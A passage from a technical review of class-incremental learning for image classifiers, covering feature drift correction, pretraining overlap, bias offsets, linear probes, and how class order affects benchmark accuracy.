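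*Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) applies this formula to a pretrained transformer and adds a loss that discourages changes in covariance. After each task, the method draws the same number of artificial features from each class's Gaussian and retrains the head on them. Moving the means raised final accuracy on ImageNet-R from 79.36% to 80.81%, and adding the covariance loss brought it to 81.60%.

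Other methods learn a map from the old feature space to the new one. AdaGauss trains a small network as the map, draws 10,000 points from each old class's Gaussian, passes them through the network and recalculates the mean and covariance. *From Joint Risk to Decision Invariance* (2026) fits a single map $z' \approx Az + b$ by ridge regression, with a penalty that keeps $A$ close to the identity. A mean $\mu$ then becomes $A\mu + b$, and a covariance $\Sigma$ becomes $A \Sigma A^{\top}$. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) uses a separate matrix for each old class and fits it to altered images that stand in for that class.

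Updating the means improves accuracy far more than updating the covariances. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, Rypeść and colleagues reached 24.6% accuracy when they updated only the covariances, 42.9% when they updated only the means, and 46.1% when they updated both.

All these methods estimate the drift of old classes without any original images of them, so the estimates are least reliable for old classes that resemble nothing in the current data. Moving a summary also can't separate classes that have come to overlap. If cats and foxes end up with the same features, a classifier can't tell them apart even with perfectly accurate means. Rypeść and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, whose training loss separates only the classes of the current task.

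### What large pretrained networks changed

Freezing the features avoids drift, but it works poorly if the features come from a small first task. Rypeść and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. FeCAM, a Gaussian classifier that freezes its features after the first task, reached 32.4%, compared with 46.1% for AdaGauss. SPARS, also trained from scratch, had an average incremental accuracy of 59.28% on CIFAR-10 in 2026, far below the 92.02% of joint training.

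A large pretrained network provides useful features before the first task begins. The table gives RanPAC's final accuracy (%) with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Each dataset is split into ten tasks, and Stanford Cars contains 196 car models.

| Classifier | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 83.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 | 37.7 |
| Ridge regression | 87.0 | 67.6 | 86.8 | 62.2 |
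| With random expansion | 89.0 | 71.8 | 88.7 | 66.0 |
| With first-task adaptation as well | 92.2 | 77.9 | 90.3 | 77.5 |
| Joint training, head only | 87.9 | 72.0 | 88.7 | 51.7 |
| Joint training, whole network | 93.8 | 86.6 | 90.5 | 86.9 |

Ridge regression helps most on Stanford Cars, where plain averages separate the classes least well. The full method comes within two points of joint training on CIFAR-100 and CUB-200 but is about nine points behind on the other two datasets.

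RanPAC was still competitive two years later, when *Navigating Semantic Drift* compared 13 methods, including its own, on the same pretrained transformer with the same class orders. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, RanPAC had the highest final accuracy, at 92.09%, and the paper's own method had 91.94%. On ImageNet-R, the paper's method led RanPAC by 81.88% to 77.94%, so continuing to train the features was worthwhile there. With 20 tasks on CIFAR-100, RanPAC reached 90.77%. The 2026 correction by Xu and colleagues, which also uses class means, reached 88.62% with the same number of tasks, though differences in pretraining could affect that comparison.

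### Whether pretraining has already covered the test classes

These networks may have already learned the "new" classes during pretraining. On CIFAR-100, the nearest class mean reached 83.4% accuracy without changing any of the transformer's weights, while Rebuffi and colleagues reached only 68.6% by training a smaller network jointly on all of CIFAR-100. Much of the accuracy evidently comes from the pretrained network rather than from incremental learning. *Navigating Semantic Drift* suggests that RanPAC does well on CIFAR-100 and CUB-200 because these datasets are closely related to ImageNet, but it doesn't test this explanation.

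Overlap in classes doesn't guarantee high accuracy, however. All the classes of ImageNet-R come from ImageNet, yet RanPAC does worse there than on CIFAR-100 or CUB-200, presumably because its drawings and paintings look different from photographs.

Comparing with joint training is also fairer than using raw accuracy, because joint training of the same network benefits from the same overlap. By this standard, class summaries can do well even after pretraining on other classes. Van de Ven and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-10 for their CIFAR-100 experiments, and the two datasets share no classes. The autoencoders reached 49.55%, only 4.5 points below the 54.08% of joint training, though both figures are low.

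Gupta and colleagues left the ImageNet classes most similar to those in CIFAR-100 out of pretraining and still reached 73.47% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. We can't treat the difference from RanPAC's 92.2% as the effect of overlap, because the methods and the pretraining differ in other ways. To measure that effect, we would have to pretrain the same network twice, with and without the overlapping classes, and fit the same classifier to both sets of features.

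The objection concerns accuracy and doesn't affect order-invariance, which comes from summing frozen features and holds however the network learned them. But order-invariance is of little use if the features are poor, and McDonnell and colleagues say their method relies completely on a good general-purpose feature extractor.

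## What remains after the bias is corrected

Correcting the scores can't fix every error, because the features may no longer separate the old classes or may never have separated classes from different tasks. Researchers have tried to measure these problems by shifting a trained network's scores, replacing its classifier head, and changing which features it learns.

### One number added to the last task

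The simplest of these tests comes from Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Replay Preserve?* They take a trained network and add the same number $b$ to the logits of all classes in the last task. They choose $b$ so that the average probability given to the last task equals that task's true share of the images, which is 10% with ten equal tasks. If $P(x_i)$ is the probability that the uncorrected network gives to the last task for image $x_i$, the condition is

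$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma\left( \log \frac{P(x_i)}{1 - P(x_i)} + b \right) = \pi$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1 / (1 + e^{-u})$, $m$ is the number of images used for fitting, and $\pi$ is the last task's true share.

Suppose a network has learned cats and dogs, then cows and horses, and we fit $b$ on one picture of each animal. The last task's share should be 0.5, and $b = -2$ achieves this.

| Picture | Probability of the last task | After adding $b = -2$ |
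|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Dog | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Cow | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Horse | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Mean | 0.81 | 0.50 |

The offset is BiC with $\alpha = 1$. It shifts the logits of "cow" and "horse" by the same amount and leaves those of "cat" and "dog" unchanged, so it can't change the ranking within the last task or among the earlier classes. It can only change whether an image is assigned to the last task or to an earlier one. Deng and colleagues use the offset to measure the bias, not as a new method.

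They combine it with an identity for the final accuracy $J$:

$$J = C - X$$

$C$ is the accuracy when the network chooses only among the classes of the correct task. $X$ is the share of images that it would get right under that restriction but assigns to another task without it. The identity holds because a correct class that scores higher than all other classes also scores higher than the others in its own task. If a network gets 80 of 100 images right when given the task, but assigns 45 of those to other tasks when not given it, its accuracy is 35%. An offset can reduce the 45 but can't help with the 20 images that the network gets wrong even when given the task. The identity separates the same two abilities as the product of within-task and task prediction, but it counts images instead of multiplying probabilities.

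$X$ includes both the errors caused by bias and those the network makes because two classes from different tasks have similar features. No single offset can correct all the errors caused by similar features.

### How much accuracy the offset recovers

Dark Experience Replay stores each exemplar with the logits the network gave it at the time, and trains the later network to reproduce them. Dark Experience Replay++ also trains on the exemplar's correct class.

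Deng and colleagues compared the two with plain replay and ER-ACE on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. They used a ResNet-18, 500 exemplars and 50 passes over each task's data. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over 32 runs.

| Method | As trained | After the offset | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 21.8 | 36.0 | 14.2 |
| ER-ACE | 34.6 | 36.3 | 1.7 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 35.2 | 40.9 | 5.7 |
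| Dark Experience Replay++ | 37.0 | 41.7 | 4.7 |

Correcting the bias with a single number raises the accuracy of plain replay by 14.2 points. It also cuts the lead of ER-ACE, which protects old classes from new images during training, from 12.8 points to 0.3. When the correct task is given, ER-ACE is 2.0 points less accurate than plain replay, so its advantage came entirely from confusing classes from different tasks less often. However, ER-ACE was designed for single passes over the data and may have other benefits there.

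Dark Experience Replay still leads plain replay by 4.8 points, and Dark Experience Replay++ leads it by 5.7. By the identity, 3.4 of those 5.7 points come from better accuracy within tasks and the other 2.3 from fewer errors across tasks.

Even after the offset, plain replay is far from joint training, which reached 68.6% in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments. Replay is 47 points below that figure without the offset and 33 points below with it, so the offset closes about 30% of the gap. This estimate is rough because the networks and training settings differ. Rebuffi and colleagues used a smaller network, and joint training of a ResNet-18 would probably do better, which would make the share smaller.

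### Which stored scores matter

The network in these experiments had outputs for all 100 classes from the start. A picture of a cat stored during the first task therefore comes with a score for "cow", recorded before the network had seen any cows. Deng and colleagues asked whether Dark Experience Replay++ needs the scores for classes the network had not yet seen, and whether it needs those for classes it already knew.

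They first stopped matching the scores of classes that arrived after the exemplar was stored. In a separate experiment, they kept all the matching but reassigned the scores of the known classes. Suppose a stored cat exemplar has scores of 2 for "dog", 0 for "rabbit" and −1 for "truck", all classes from the same task. The reassignment gives 2 to "rabbit", 0 to "truck" and −1 to "dog". The score for "cat" and the total probability of each task don't change.

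The table shows how many points accuracy fell with each change, averaged over eight runs. A negative number means accuracy rose. The researchers fitted the offsets on 500 training images withheld from the network.

| Change to the training | Cost as trained | Cost after the offset | Cost with the correct task given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching of later classes | 14.9 | 1.8 | −5.0 |
| Reassigned scores of known classes | 4.3 | 4.0 | 12.4 |

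Of the two, matching the scores of later classes appears to matter more before the offset and less after it. It works mostly as a bias correction built into training. The stored scores keep the scores of newer classes low on old pictures, and the exact stored values hardly matter. Replacing them all with −2 left accuracy within one point of the original method's, both before and after the offset.

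The reassigned scores cause a different problem, because they give the network false information about which classes look alike. The original scores for a stored cat image, for example, indicate that cats look more like dogs than like trucks. Reassignment lowers accuracy by 12.4 points when the network is given the correct task, but it lowers final accuracy by only 4.3 points because the network would have assigned many of those images to other tasks anyway. The damage that remains after the offset is therefore largely poorer discrimination within tasks rather than confusion between them.

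Some of the drop from the reassignment may come from the false information. Another experiment replaced the scores of all the known classes of a task, except the correct one, with their average. This removed the information without adding anything false, and still caused a drop of 3.4 points before any offset.

### How far the offset test reaches

A single offset corrects only the balance between the last task and earlier ones. It does not correct any bias among the earlier tasks, such as the disadvantage Ma and Zhu found for the oldest classes. Deng and colleagues therefore also fitted a separate offset for each task. With these offsets, the leads of the two Dark Experience Replay methods over plain replay changed by less than half a point, so a finer correction would not have removed them.

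The small loss from deleting the later scores is less stable. After a single offset, deleting them lost 1.8 points with the ResNet-18 but gained 1.6 with a ResNet-32 and 0.6 with a narrower ResNet-18. With one offset per task, all three networks did better without the matching, by 2.4 to 3.0 points. The loss from reassignment stayed between 3.2 and 4.4 points.

The experiments with stored scores also depend on the fixed head, because a head that grows with each task produces no scores for future classes. The results with a constant also do not apply if the learner updates its stored scores. X-DER, a later version of Dark Experience Replay, rewrites the scores of new classes once the network has learned them, and replacing those scores with their mean lowered performance by 6.4 points.

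All the image networks were small by current standards. The offset also assumes that the frequency of each task at test time is known. When the last task made up half of the test images, an offset fitted for a share of one tenth lowered accuracy by 6.1 to 7.6 points.

### What a new classifier can recover

Shifting the scores tests for only one kind of fault in the classifier head. A linear probe replaces the head with a new linear classifier, trained on the frozen features of all the old images. If the probe does well, the features still contain information that the original head does not use.

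Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, applied this to CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with the task label given. The table shows accuracy on the first task after the network had learned all ten. Each method had scored about 82% on that task when it was first learned.

| Method | Network's own head | Linear probe |
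|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| LwF | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Replay, 5 exemplars per class | 52.1% | 74.2% |
| Replay, 20 exemplars per class | 61.3% | 76.0% |

Finetuning lost 61 points on the first task, and the probe recovered 44 of them. The methods differ by 40 points when evaluated with their own heads but by only 11 when evaluated on their features. Much of the apparent knowledge loss is a mismatch between the head and features that have changed.

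Probes at different depths show where in a network forgetting occurs. In an experiment with two CIFAR-10 tasks, a ResNet's accuracy on the first task fell to 63.6% after training on the second. The accuracy of a probe on its last block fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%, and that of probes on the first two blocks improved slightly.

These probes had to separate only the classes within a single task. They can do this even when the features don't reliably distinguish classes from different tasks, such as cats and cows. Davari and colleagues list the lack of class-incremental experiments as a limitation.

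Lanzillotta and colleagues tested class-incremental learning with one probe for all classes. They call the drop in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting and the drop in the probe's accuracy deep forgetting. When they split CIFAR-100 into four tasks and kept 5% of the old data, shallow forgetting was 52.3 points and deep forgetting was 26.2. When the network was given the task label and had a separate head for each task, the figures were 18.5 and 14.9. The head's failure therefore adds much more forgetting when the network must distinguish among all classes.

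Features accounted for half of the loss in this network, but that share can't be assumed to be normal. The network had only ten features for 100 classes, which probably made the old classes harder to keep apart. With pretrained networks, the researchers found almost no deep forgetting. The figure for shallow forgetting also includes the effect of having more classes to choose from, as forgetting measures usually do.

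Their theory suggests why features can survive so well. Once a network has fitted its current classes, training changes the features only in the directions that separate those classes. Without replay, the information that distinguishes the old classes remains in the other directions. Weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero, multiplies this information by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, $\eta$ was 0.1, $\lambda$ was 0.0001, and each task took about 15,600 steps, which would shrink the old class means by at most 14% per task. The formula describes only the late phase of training, so the features could be damaged more when a new task begins.

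A probe trains on all the old images, which gives it a large advantage over a real learner. A better head could approach the probe's accuracy limit, but bias correction can't be expected to reach it. In the networks of Lanzillotta and colleagues, the gap between head and probe remained even with balanced batches. By contrast, BiC's scale and offset achieved most of the gain from retraining the head. Wu and colleagues did not balance their batches, so more of the head's error was probably a simple bias.

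Some researchers train the probe on every class in the benchmark, including those the network hasn't learned yet. *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) does this with the full ImageNet after each stage, and *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) also uses data from all tasks. Such a probe measures how useful the features are in general, but its accuracy doesn't measure forgetting directly, because an improvement on future classes can hide damage to old ones.

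### Features that separate tasks

Even undamaged features may not be enough to distinguish classes from different tasks. In an example from Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues, the first task contains a red and a blue square, and the second a red and a blue circle. A network can solve each task by colour alone, but to tell all four classes apart it also needs shape, which they call a cross-task feature.

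One experiment measured the value of such features by training two versions of replay. The feature extractor learned from a softmax over all classes in the first version and from a separate softmax for each task in the second, so in the second the loss never rewarded it for telling tasks apart. Both versions then froze the extractor and retrained the head on a balanced memory, using all classes. The table gives final accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks.

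| Loss for the feature extractor | 5 exemplars per class | 10 per class | 20 per class | All old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes together | 19.1 | 31.5 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| Each task separately | 20.1 | 27.4 | 34.8 | 56.6 |

Learning cross-task features adds 10.2 points with all the old data and 5.8 with 20 exemplars per class, so a small memory provides more than half of the benefit. With five exemplars per class, the benefit disappears. The benefit is larger in longer sequences. With 20 tasks, these features add 15.2 points with all the old data and 7.4 with 20 exemplars per class.

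Cross-task features account for less than half of the gap. Even without them, accuracy rises by 21.8 points when the memory grows from 20 exemplars per class to all the data. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suggest that the network mainly needs better features within each task, which it could gain by transferring knowledge between tasks. They point out that accuracy also rises with memory size when the task label is given.

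But the memory also determines how well the head is trained. The final rebalancing uses either 20 exemplars per class or, when all the data is kept, the full training set. Some of the 21.8 points must therefore come from a better head rather than better features. Retraining the head of the 20-exemplar network on all the data would show how many, since its features would stay the same.

### When each task is a different kind of image

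Inter-task confusion should matter most when the tasks have little in common. Masana and colleagues use this to explain why bias correction had no clear advantage in their experiment with different image collections. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on flowers, indoor scenes, birds, cars, aircraft and human actions in turn, treating each collection as one task and keeping five exemplars per class.

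They add that the weights and activations drift further when tasks differ this much. Correcting the bias adjusts a task's outputs but doesn't produce features that separate a bird from an aircraft. Apart from forgetting, the last task was also hard because recognising an action depends heavily on the surroundings. Even joint training lost some accuracy when it was added.

Another possible explanation is the small memory, because BiC and EEIL both depend on the exemplars for their corrections. A second experiment makes it less likely that memory size is the only explanation. Masana and colleagues divided photographs of 1,000 people into 25 tasks, with a fixed memory that also held five exemplars per person by the end. The most accurate methods were LUCIR, BiC and IL2M, which all correct the bias. LUCIR reached 73.0%, only 4.2 points more than finetuning with exemplars.

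The two experiments differ in ways other than task similarity, such as the number of tasks and the size of the memory in the early stages. Neither experiment included a linear probe or measured how much accuracy an ideal offset would recover. Inter-task confusion is a plausible explanation, but the accuracies alone can't rule out damaged features or a poorly fitted correction.

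## How class order changes the difficulty

The class order determines which classes a network trains on together. Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020) complained in *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* that benchmarks routinely failed to account for the effect of task order. Most researchers now average results over a few random orders, which can hide large differences between them.

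### How many orders there are

Suppose $N$ classes fall into $K$ tasks of $M$ classes each. There are $N!$ ways to line up the classes, but rearranging the classes within a task changes nothing, so we divide by $M!$ once for each task:

$$\frac{N!}{(M!)^K}$$

Class orders differ in which classes share a task and in the sequence of the tasks. Six classes can be paired into three tasks in 15 ways, and each set of three tasks can be arranged in six sequences, which gives 15 × 6 = 90 orders. Split MNIST has 113,400 orders, and CIFAR-100 in ten tasks has about $10^{92}$.

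Experimenters typically run three to five of these orders. *The Lie of the Average*, a paper by Lai and colleagues that examines this practice, lists 0, 42 and 1993 as the usual random seeds. A seed fixes the output of a random number generator, so each seed always produces the same class order for a given dataset. The seed 1993 comes from iCaRL's code, and some later papers test only the order it produces.

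### All 90 orders of six classes

Six classes are few enough to test in every order. Lai and colleagues did this for 11 methods, using six CIFAR-100 classes split into three tasks. EWC's final accuracy ranged from 12.50% to 39.00%, depending on the order. HiDe-Prompt, which steers a pretrained transformer with small learned inputs called prompts, ranged from 72.50% to 91.17%. RanPAC, whose frozen features make its final classifier almost independent of the order, ranged only from 98.50% to 98.83%, a difference of two correctly classified images in a test set of 600.

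The three usual seeds missed most of this variation. iCaRL scored 43.00% with all three, although its accuracy over the 90 orders ranged from 36.33% to 53.33%. The seeds can also reverse a comparison between methods. EWC's worst accuracy with the three seeds was 26.17%, higher than the 24.17% of Dynamically Expandable Representation. Over all 90 orders, Dynamically Expandable Representation had the better worst case, 16.83% against 12.50%.

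EWC's range probably reflects the difficulty of the last task more than the amount of forgetting. A network that has retained only the last two of six classes scores 33.3% if it recognises both perfectly and 16.7% if it guesses between them. EWC's accuracies cover slightly more than this interval, so much of the variation could come from how easy the last two classes are to tell apart.

### Separating order from chance

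Two training runs with the same class order also give different results, so the highest and lowest of 90 runs would differ somewhat even if the order had no effect.

Aouaidjia, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchAdaNet*, measured the variation from random seeds and from class order separately. Their method learns features by reconstructing images and then trains a linear classifier on them. They ran it with 15 random seeds in one class order, then with one seed in five random class orders. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in per cent, with CIFAR-10 split into five tasks and CIFAR-100 into 20.

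| Dataset and network | 15 seeds, one order | One seed, five orders |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 64.8–67.0 | 62.9–69.7 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 63.8–65.1 | 61.8–67.7 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 17.9–28.5 | 28.8–31.9 |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | 29.3–32.9 | 33.9–36.6 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the class order affected results three to five times as much as changing the seed, even though there were only five orders. On CIFAR-100, the convolutional network's results varied far more between seeds than between orders.

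Aouaidjia and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't depend on the specific class order on either dataset. But on CIFAR-100, every random-order run was more accurate than every fixed-order run, for both networks. If the training settings were otherwise the same, the fixed order was probably harder than all five random ones, and the narrow range across those five understates the effect of order.

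### Searching for the easiest and hardest orders

Testing every class order is impossible for a full benchmark, so finding extreme orders requires a method that does not train on each one. According to *Utilizing Priming to Identify Optimal Class Ordering to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022), earlier attempts to choose an order typically used the confusion matrix of a network already trained on the entire dataset. Lai and colleagues propose EDGE, a protocol that needs only the class names.

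It scores an order by the similarity between the classes of neighbouring tasks:

$$S = \frac{K}{(K-1)N} \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \sum_{c \in C^i} \sum_{c' \in C^{i+1}} \text{sim}(c, c')$$

Suppose we divide cats, dogs, cars and trucks into two tasks. Let the similarity be 0.9 for cat and dog, 0.9 for car and truck, and 0.2 for every other pair. With cats and dogs in one task and cars and trucks in the other, the four similarities between tasks add up to 0.8, and $S$ is 0.4. With cats and cars in one task and dogs and trucks in the other, they add up to 2.2, and $S$ is 1.1. EDGE treats the first order as hard and the second as easy.

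The protocol works as follows:

1. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, turns each class name into a list of numbers. The cosine between two lists is the similarity of the two classes.
2. To build a hard order, a clustering algorithm groups similar classes. EDGE fits the clusters into tasks of equal size, keeping similar classes together where possible.
3. The task least similar to all the others comes first. EDGE then repeatedly adds the remaining task that is least similar to those already placed.
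4. EDGE repeats these steps with finer and coarser clusters and keeps the order with the lowest $S$.
5. To build an easy order, it does the reverse. It spreads similar classes over different tasks, places similar tasks next to each other, and keeps the order with the highest $S$.
6. The researcher trains the model on the hard order, the easy order and one random order, and reports the mean and standard deviation of the three accuracies.

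For 100 classes in ten tasks, the search takes about half a second. The table compares its results, in per cent, with the true range for six CIFAR-100 classes. L2P also uses prompts.

| Method | All 90 orders | Three usual seeds | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.50–39.00 | 26.17–27.50 | 12.50–28.17 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 16.83–45.50 | 24.17–34.17 | 26.35–41.33 |
| iCaRL | 36.33–53.33 | 43.00–43.00 | 38.50–43.33 |
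| MEMO | 21.83–56.67 | 36.50–51.17 | 35.67–56.67 |
| L2P | 71.83–92.50 | 83.83–87.33 | 72.83–92.00 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 72.50–91.17 | 79.67–90.67 | 73.00–90.75 |
| RanPAC | 98.50–98.83 | 98.67–98.83 | 98.67–98.83 |

EDGE recovers over 90% of the true range for L2P and HiDe-Prompt but only 28% for iCaRL. The median over all 11 methods is 59%, compared with 17% for the usual three seeds. EDGE's hard order can also be much easier than the hardest one. For example, MEMO scored 35.67% on EDGE's hard order but 21.83% on the worst of the 90 orders.

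The similarities are computed from class names, so their accuracy depends on how well the names describe the classes. On the standard image collections, 77% to 83% of classes stayed in the same task when Lai and colleagues used similarities between images instead. For a collection of skin lesions with technical names, the rank correlation between the two kinds of similarity was only 0.28. It rose to 0.65 when a language model expanded each name into a short visual description.

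They also asked a language model to write hard and easy class orders directly, which worked poorly. MOS, a method that adapts a pretrained transformer, was slightly more accurate on the "hard" order than on the "easy" one.

### What EDGE finds on full benchmarks

Nobody knows the true range for a full benchmark, but it must be at least as wide as the one EDGE reports, because every order EDGE finds is a real one. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

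| Method | CIFAR-100, usual seeds | CIFAR-100, EDGE | CUB-200, usual seeds | CUB-200, EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 13.83–14.94 | 13.79–17.22 | 10.31–10.90 | 8.18–10.31 |
| iCaRL | 36.60–41.54 | 34.16–40.56 | 32.10–32.57 | 30.40–35.28 |
| TagFex | 62.23–62.69 | 60.78–68.80 | 46.06–47.12 | 42.62–49.89 |
| L2P | 82.93–84.48 | 81.67–84.62 | 66.18–68.56 | 59.75–76.00 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 85.06–86.20 | 84.25–87.36 | 81.69–82.77 | 80.49–85.44 |
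| MOS | 90.69–91.22 | 90.79–91.22 | 88.87–89.39 | 87.69–90.16 |
| RanPAC | 90.32–90.87 | 90.25–90.87 | 89.34–89.75 | 89.31–89.90 |

The ranges on CIFAR-100 are much narrower than in the six-class experiment. HiDe-Prompt's shrinks from 18.7 points to 3.1, and EWC's from 26.5 to 3.4. This is probably because a task with more classes mixes easy and hard distinctions in most orders. The 20-point differences from the six-class experiment are therefore a poor guide to standard benchmarks, although L2P still varies by 16 points on CUB-200.

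Class order can also change which method ranks first. On CUB-200, MOS's best accuracy was higher than RanPAC's (90.16% against 89.90%), but its worst accuracy was lower (87.69% against 89.31%).

To see how extreme EDGE's hard and easy orders are, Lai and colleagues ran L2P on CUB-200 with 600 random orders. L2P reached 58.5% accuracy on the hard order and 72.3% on the easy one. Only six random orders gave lower accuracy than the hard order, the lowest being 57.55%, and none gave higher accuracy than the easy order. With a single search, EDGE had therefore found an order among roughly the hardest 1%.

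However, the standard deviation of such extreme runs is a poor estimate of the variation among ordinary orders. Lai and colleagues say that accuracy over orders is roughly normally distributed. If so, 600 draws should span about six standard deviations, and since they spanned less than 14.8 points, one standard deviation is at most about 2.4 points. Three runs that include 58.5% and 72.3% have a standard deviation of at least 5.6 points, whatever the third result is. In the main comparison, the standard deviation over the three usual seeds was 1.0 point for L2P on CUB-200, which is too low.

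This estimate is rough because the evidence for a normal distribution is indirect. The researchers tested for it only after transforming the accuracies with a power chosen to make them look as normal as possible.

### How many random orders are enough

Lai and colleagues also argue that random sampling is impractical even for estimating the mean. For 100 classes, they calculate that about 20,000 orders are needed to estimate mean accuracy to within 0.1, or ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. When the number of orders tested, $L$, is small compared with the total number, $|\Omega|$, their condition is approximately

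$$L \geq \frac{\ln(2|\Omega| / \delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is the tolerance and $\delta = 0.05$ is the permitted chance of failure. With $10^{92}$ orders, this gives about 10,800. The figure of 20,000 comes from a looser approximation of $|\Omega|$.

But $|\Omega|$ doesn't belong in the formula. It enters through a union bound, a technique for making many estimates hold at once. The proof allows each of the $|\Omega|$ orders a failure probability of only $\delta / |\Omega|$, although there is just one mean to estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to random samples of any quantity between 0 and 1, gives

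$$L \geq \frac{\ln(2 / \delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{3.69}{0.02} \approx 184$$

This holds whether there are 90 orders or $10^{92}$, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country.

Even 184 orders is a conservative estimate, because the inequality allows accuracies anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the standard deviation across orders is 2.4 points, as estimated for L2P on CUB-200, the mean of three random orders has a standard error of 1.4 points. About 22 orders would be enough to estimate the mean to within one point with 95% confidence.

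According to a second theorem in the paper, including an easy and a hard order reduces the number of orders required from 20,000 to about 50 if the accuracies of these two orders differ by 0.1. Most of this reduction comes from assuming that all accuracies lie within that 0.1 range. Under the same assumption, random sampling would also need far fewer orders.

The paper also describes the means from random sampling as biased. The mean of a truly random sample is unbiased, though it can be far off when the sample is small. Reusing the same seeds is a different problem, because if the orders from seeds 0, 42 and 1993 happen to be easy for some dataset, every paper that uses them will overestimate accuracy, and averaging their results won't correct this. The standard deviation formula in these papers also divides by three instead of two, which makes the variance a third too small on average.

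The objection that a few random orders miss the extremes is much stronger. Three random orders have a 14% chance of including one of the hardest 5%, and raising that chance to 95% takes 59 orders. EDGE is useful because it searches for such orders directly. Its advantage was smaller in the six-class experiment, where five or six random orders described the distribution of accuracies as well as EDGE's three did.

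If classes arrive in random order, a system will almost never meet the hardest of the $10^{92}$ orders, and the mean is a reasonable guide. But new classes often arrive in related groups, as when a shop adds a line of shoes, so orders that are rare in a random sample may be common in practice.

### Orders that group similar classes

In the experiments, class orders that group similar classes into the same task are mostly harder. This may seem surprising, because a network that sees cats and dogs in the same task can compare them directly, which leaves only easy distinctions, such as cat and car, between tasks.

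Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation*, trained LwF on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks with three class orders: alphabetical order, iCaRL's random order, and an order that grouped similar classes by the dataset's 20 broad categories. Forgetting and accuracy loss were clearly greatest with the grouped order.

Most of their experiments supply the task label at test time, and this one may have too. If so, accuracy is lower partly because choosing among ten similar classes is harder than choosing among ten varied ones. That doesn't explain the greater forgetting, which Lai and colleagues suggest happens because a network's weights change more when it moves between dissimilar tasks.

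Class order matters less when a method stores exemplars. The survey that compared five bias corrections with finetuning also tested grouped orders on CIFAR-100, with the groups arranged from easy to hard and from hard to easy. It measured difficulty by the accuracy of a jointly trained network. Grouped orders could give much lower accuracy than random ones, and LwF without exemplars was especially sensitive. With 20 exemplars per class, the accuracy of finetuning and BiC varied much less, and the survey concluded that random orders are often sufficient for methods with exemplars.

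Lai and colleagues' results support this only in part. On the full CIFAR-100, iCaRL's accuracy ranged over 6.4 points with EDGE and 4.9 points with the usual seeds, so random orders captured most of the variation found with EDGE. But TagFex, which also uses exemplars, had a range of 8.0 points with EDGE and only 0.5 with the usual seeds. Storing exemplars evidently doesn't guarantee that random orders will capture most of the variation.

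In these experiments, the benefits of varied tasks seem to outweigh the extra inter-task confusion that separating similar classes should cause. A varied task requires a wider range of features, which are more likely to be useful for the next task. The balance could be different for almost identical classes, where direct comparison matters more.

### A linear model of task order

*Order-Robust Class Incremental Learning* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theory that Lin and colleagues published in 2023. The theory concerns a linear model that learns $T$ regression tasks in turn. Each task $i$ has its own best weights $w_i^*$ and supplies $n$ random examples. The model has $p$ weights, with $p > n + 1$, so many settings of the weights fit a task's examples exactly, and training moves the model to the one nearest its current weights.

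The $n$ examples determine the weights in only $n$ of the $p$ dimensions. On average, a share $r = 1 - n/p$ of the squared distance to any fixed point is therefore left unchanged. After the model has learned task $i$, its expected squared distance from the best weights of task $k$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert w_i - w_k^* \rVert^2 = r\, \mathbb{E}\lVert w_{i-1} - w_k^* \rVert^2 + (1 - r) \lVert w_i^* - w_k^* \rVert^2 + \text{noise}$$

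Applying this formula for every task in the sequence and averaging over $k$ gives the expected error of the final model. Only one part of it depends on the order:

$$\frac{1-r}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} r^{T-i} D_i, \qquad D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \lVert w_i^* - w_k^* \rVert^2$$

$D_i$ measures how unusual task $i$ is compared with all the others. The factor $r^{T-i}$ is largest for the last task, so an unusual task does the most damage when it comes last.

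Suppose the best weights of three tasks lie on a line at 0, 1 and 5, and $r$ is 0.5. The values of $D_i$ are then 26, 17 and 41. If the tasks come in the order 5, 0, 1, the order-dependent part of the error is 6.7. If they come in the order 1, 0, 5, it is 9.7.

The model explains why the order of tasks can matter even when their contents stay the same, but it leaves out much of class-incremental learning. All its tasks share the same output, so tasks that are far apart require conflicting answers, whereas a classifier has a separate output for each class. The model also has no softmax, so it doesn't cover task-recency bias or the way raising one class's probability lowers that of others.

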